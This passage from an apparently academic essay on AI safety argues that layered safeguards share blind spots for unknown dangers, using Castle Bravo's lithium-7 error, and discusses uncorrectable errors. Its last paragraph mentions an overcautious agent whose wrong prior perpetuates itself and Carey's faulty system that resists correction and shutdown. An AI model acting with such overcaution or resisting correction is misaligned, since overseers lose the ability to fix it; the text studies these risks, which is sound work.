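The sources of a danger prior also share causes of failure. Designers, mentors and the writers of a model's training text went to the same schools and read the same books. In early 1954, a designer's rule, a physicist's advice and a model trained on the physics literature might all have treated lithium-7 as harmless in a bomb. We should expect such shared gaps for any danger that nobody has met. Layering these sources helps most when one person knows something that another does not, and much less when nobody knows it.

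The pessimistic agent can help as a different kind of layer because its caution doesn't depend on anyone knowing about the particular danger. Its failures should therefore overlap less with those of a textbook, though they still overlap somewhat because the agent hands difficult cases to a mentor who has read the textbook.

### Errors that nobody can correct afterwards

Layers usually improve because people learn from failures. After Castle Bravo, physicists no longer ignored lithium-7, and after a fatal gas leak, a gas company can add an odor so that people notice the next one. When people can learn this way, moving the alignment problem to a human supplier is a good trade, since the supplier's errors shrink over time. It is a much worse trade if the first error kills everyone, because nobody would be left to correct the prior.

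A wrong prior can also perpetuate itself without any catastrophe, as it does for the overcautious agent in the button example, and then somebody outside has to correct it. In Carey's faulty system, the error in its beliefs also makes it resist correction. Dung and Mai suggest keeping alternative methods in reserve, such as training methods that make resistance to shutdown less likely, in case the present ones prove inadequate. People can switch to these only if they notice the fault in time and the system already in use lets them replace it.
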